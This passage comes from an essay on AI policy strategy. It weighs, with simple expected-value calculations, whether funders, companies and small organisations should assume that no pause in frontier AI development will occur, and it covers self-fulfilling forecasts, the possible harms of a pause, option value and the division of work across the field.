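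The assumption can also make a pause less likely. Funders who expect no pause don't pay for verification, so when a minister asks whether anyone could check Chinese compliance, the experts have to say no. The minister then drops the idea, which seems to confirm the funders' forecast. Companies can reinforce the assumption in one another too, when executives who favour slowing down keep that view private. John Schulman hoped *Pacing the Frontier* would create common knowledge, which counters this by showing those executives that their rivals agree.

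This can't explain everything. Trump refused to slow down in September 2026 because he wanted to win, and a larger verification budget would hardly have changed his answer. In a true prisoner's dilemma, confidence that the other side will cooperate makes no difference. The effect is strongest where a government would stop if it thought the plan could work, and nobody knows how often that happens.

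Most planners can't change *p* much. Trump and Xi could each change it a lot, and quickly. Amodei could change it somewhat. Within two days of his September essay, several competitors publicly supported a slower pace, but the US government did not. The largest funders matter because the field is small. At an assumed $500,000 a year for each researcher, doubling a field of 50 people would cost $25 million a year, or about 2.5% of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety in 2026.

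One researcher's effect is tiny. If 50 extra people together raised *p* by 2 points, each would add 0.04 points on average, which at the values above would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.002 points. If *C* is 0.05 for the group, each would cut the risk by only 0.001 points by working elsewhere. A small influence on *p* can therefore still be worth having when the alternatives are also small. Individual effects can differ greatly from these averages, and the engineer who fixes the one flaw that Chinese inspectors object to may matter far more than the other 49 people.

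### Effort wasted and harm done

With *p* at 5%, there is a 95% chance that no window opens and much of the preparation achieves nothing. A charity should be willing to take bets like that, but the loss still matters, and it is greatest in the case that worries people most. If AI automates research in 2027, an engineer who spends that year on a three-year verification project will have finished nothing useful, and could have spent it improving the monitoring of AI systems that companies were about to rely on. As time runs out, *C* rises and long projects become less likely to prove useful.

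Advocates can also lose credibility. Suppose a group's public campaign for a pause makes lawmakers take the group less seriously, which cuts the chance of a testing law by 2 percentage points. If the law would have removed 3 points of risk, the campaign adds 0.06 points of risk. *C* then rises from 0.05 to 0.11, and *p* has to be above 2.75% for the effort to be worthwhile. Someone who builds tamper-proof sensors is much less likely to lose credibility than someone who repeatedly predicts a treaty. An estimate for the engineering should include neither the political harm nor the political benefits of a campaign.

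More seriously, a pause might do harm even if it ran as planned, which would make *V* negative. In the 2023 debate in *Pause For Thought*, Nora Belrose expected governments to require approval for safety research too, because it can also make AI more capable, and thought this would slow the research substantially. In the same debate, Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who writes with Scher) worried that a temporary pause could become indefinite, like the ban on above-ground nuclear tests. He thought it would then either collapse, releasing the compute overhang all at once, or need ever harsher international pressure to sustain it.

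If a working pause would add 5 points of risk, preparation raises the total by 0.05 × 0.4 × 5 = 0.1 points and wastes the money spent on it, because it only makes governments more likely to succeed in doing something harmful. A planner who is confident that a pause would add risk should not build the tools.

Most people ought to be less sure. If someone thinks a pause is 70% likely to remove 10 points of risk and 30% likely to add 10, their average *V* is 4, and preparation gains 0.08 points, which is still more than *C*. At 60% and 40%, the average is 2 and the gain is 0.04 points, which is less than *C*.

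But a government that can pause can also choose not to. If officials could tell in advance whether a pause would be harmful, and declined the harmful kind, the 60–40 planner would count only the good case, raising the average to 6 and the gain to 0.12 points. The difference between 0.04 and 0.12 is option value, the value of being able to choose later. It depends entirely on officials choosing well, which they may not do after a disaster, when voters are demanding action.

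In the model, a failed pause leaves the world no worse off, but a real one could use up the lead of careful companies or turn the public against any later attempt. If a failed pause adds *D* points of risk, preparation is worth *p* × (*q*₁ − *q*₀) × (*V* + *D*), because preventing a failure avoids the harm as well as securing the benefit. If *D* is 5 points, the gain rises from 0.2 to 0.3 points.

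This matters to people who dread a clumsy intervention. Governments may well stop AI development in a panic, whatever researchers advise. IFP doesn't think present conditions justify a slowdown, but it fears that a public backlash would lead to measures such as a general ban on data centres. If a pause might come anyway, its critics have a reason to help design it. Their better argument against preparation is that having the tools would tempt governments to impose pauses they would otherwise have avoided. That argument is strongest if even a well-prepared pause is more likely to do harm than good.

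### One planner and the whole field

A small organisation can often assume that there will be no pause and lose almost nothing. The 50 people in the example remove 0.2 points of risk between them, or 0.004 each. A biologist who joined them might remove a tenth of that, 0.0004 points, compared with perhaps 0.001 by continuing to work on vaccines. The biologist should stay with vaccines whether *p* is 5% or 10%, and so doesn't need to study Chinese politics to estimate it more precisely. A hardware engineer with experience of tamper-proof chips is in nearly the opposite position.

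The biologist's choice may not be right for everyone, because the first people to work on a neglected problem usually achieve the most. Suppose the first 50 people raise the chance that a pause works from 0.1 to 0.5, and the next 50 raise it only to 0.55. Each of the first 50 removes 0.004 points of risk, but each of the next 50 removes only 0.0005, half of what they could remove by working elsewhere. In this example, the field does best if 50 people move to work on a pause and the rest stay where they are.

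If a hundred organisations each conclude that a pause is unlikely and that someone else must be preparing for one, nobody prepares. Each decision looks reasonable to the organisation making it, so none of them sees the problem. A small group can guard against this by finding out who is doing the work. In 2026 a few dozen people are, so a group with suitable engineers or diplomats has less excuse for leaving it to others than it would if thousands were.

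Large actors can't rely on others in the same way. If the biggest funder treats a 5% chance as zero, the field loses most of its money, and few others can make up the difference. The US government would be leaving the work to China, and a frontier company would be leaving it to competitors who have no more reason to do it. These actors also have the most influence over *p*, so the assumption is most likely to be self-fulfilling when they adopt it.

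A small group can also do harm through what it tells other people. A laboratory that works only on model security does no harm by ignoring treaties, but if its director tells a Senate committee that a pause can never happen, the senators will probably mistake a working assumption for an expert forecast. The director could instead say that the laboratory doesn't work on pauses and hasn't studied whether one is possible.

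Small groups should also set a date to review the assumption. Kokotajlo's team changed its forecast for automated research by more than a year in less than three months. In January 2026 Amodei thought a slowdown was basically impossible, and in September he proposed one. An organisation that adopts the no-pause assumption for its 2027 budget can reconsider in 2028, but if it has let its only arms-control specialist go, it may be unable to hire another when a pause becomes possible, because by then both governments will be looking for the same people.
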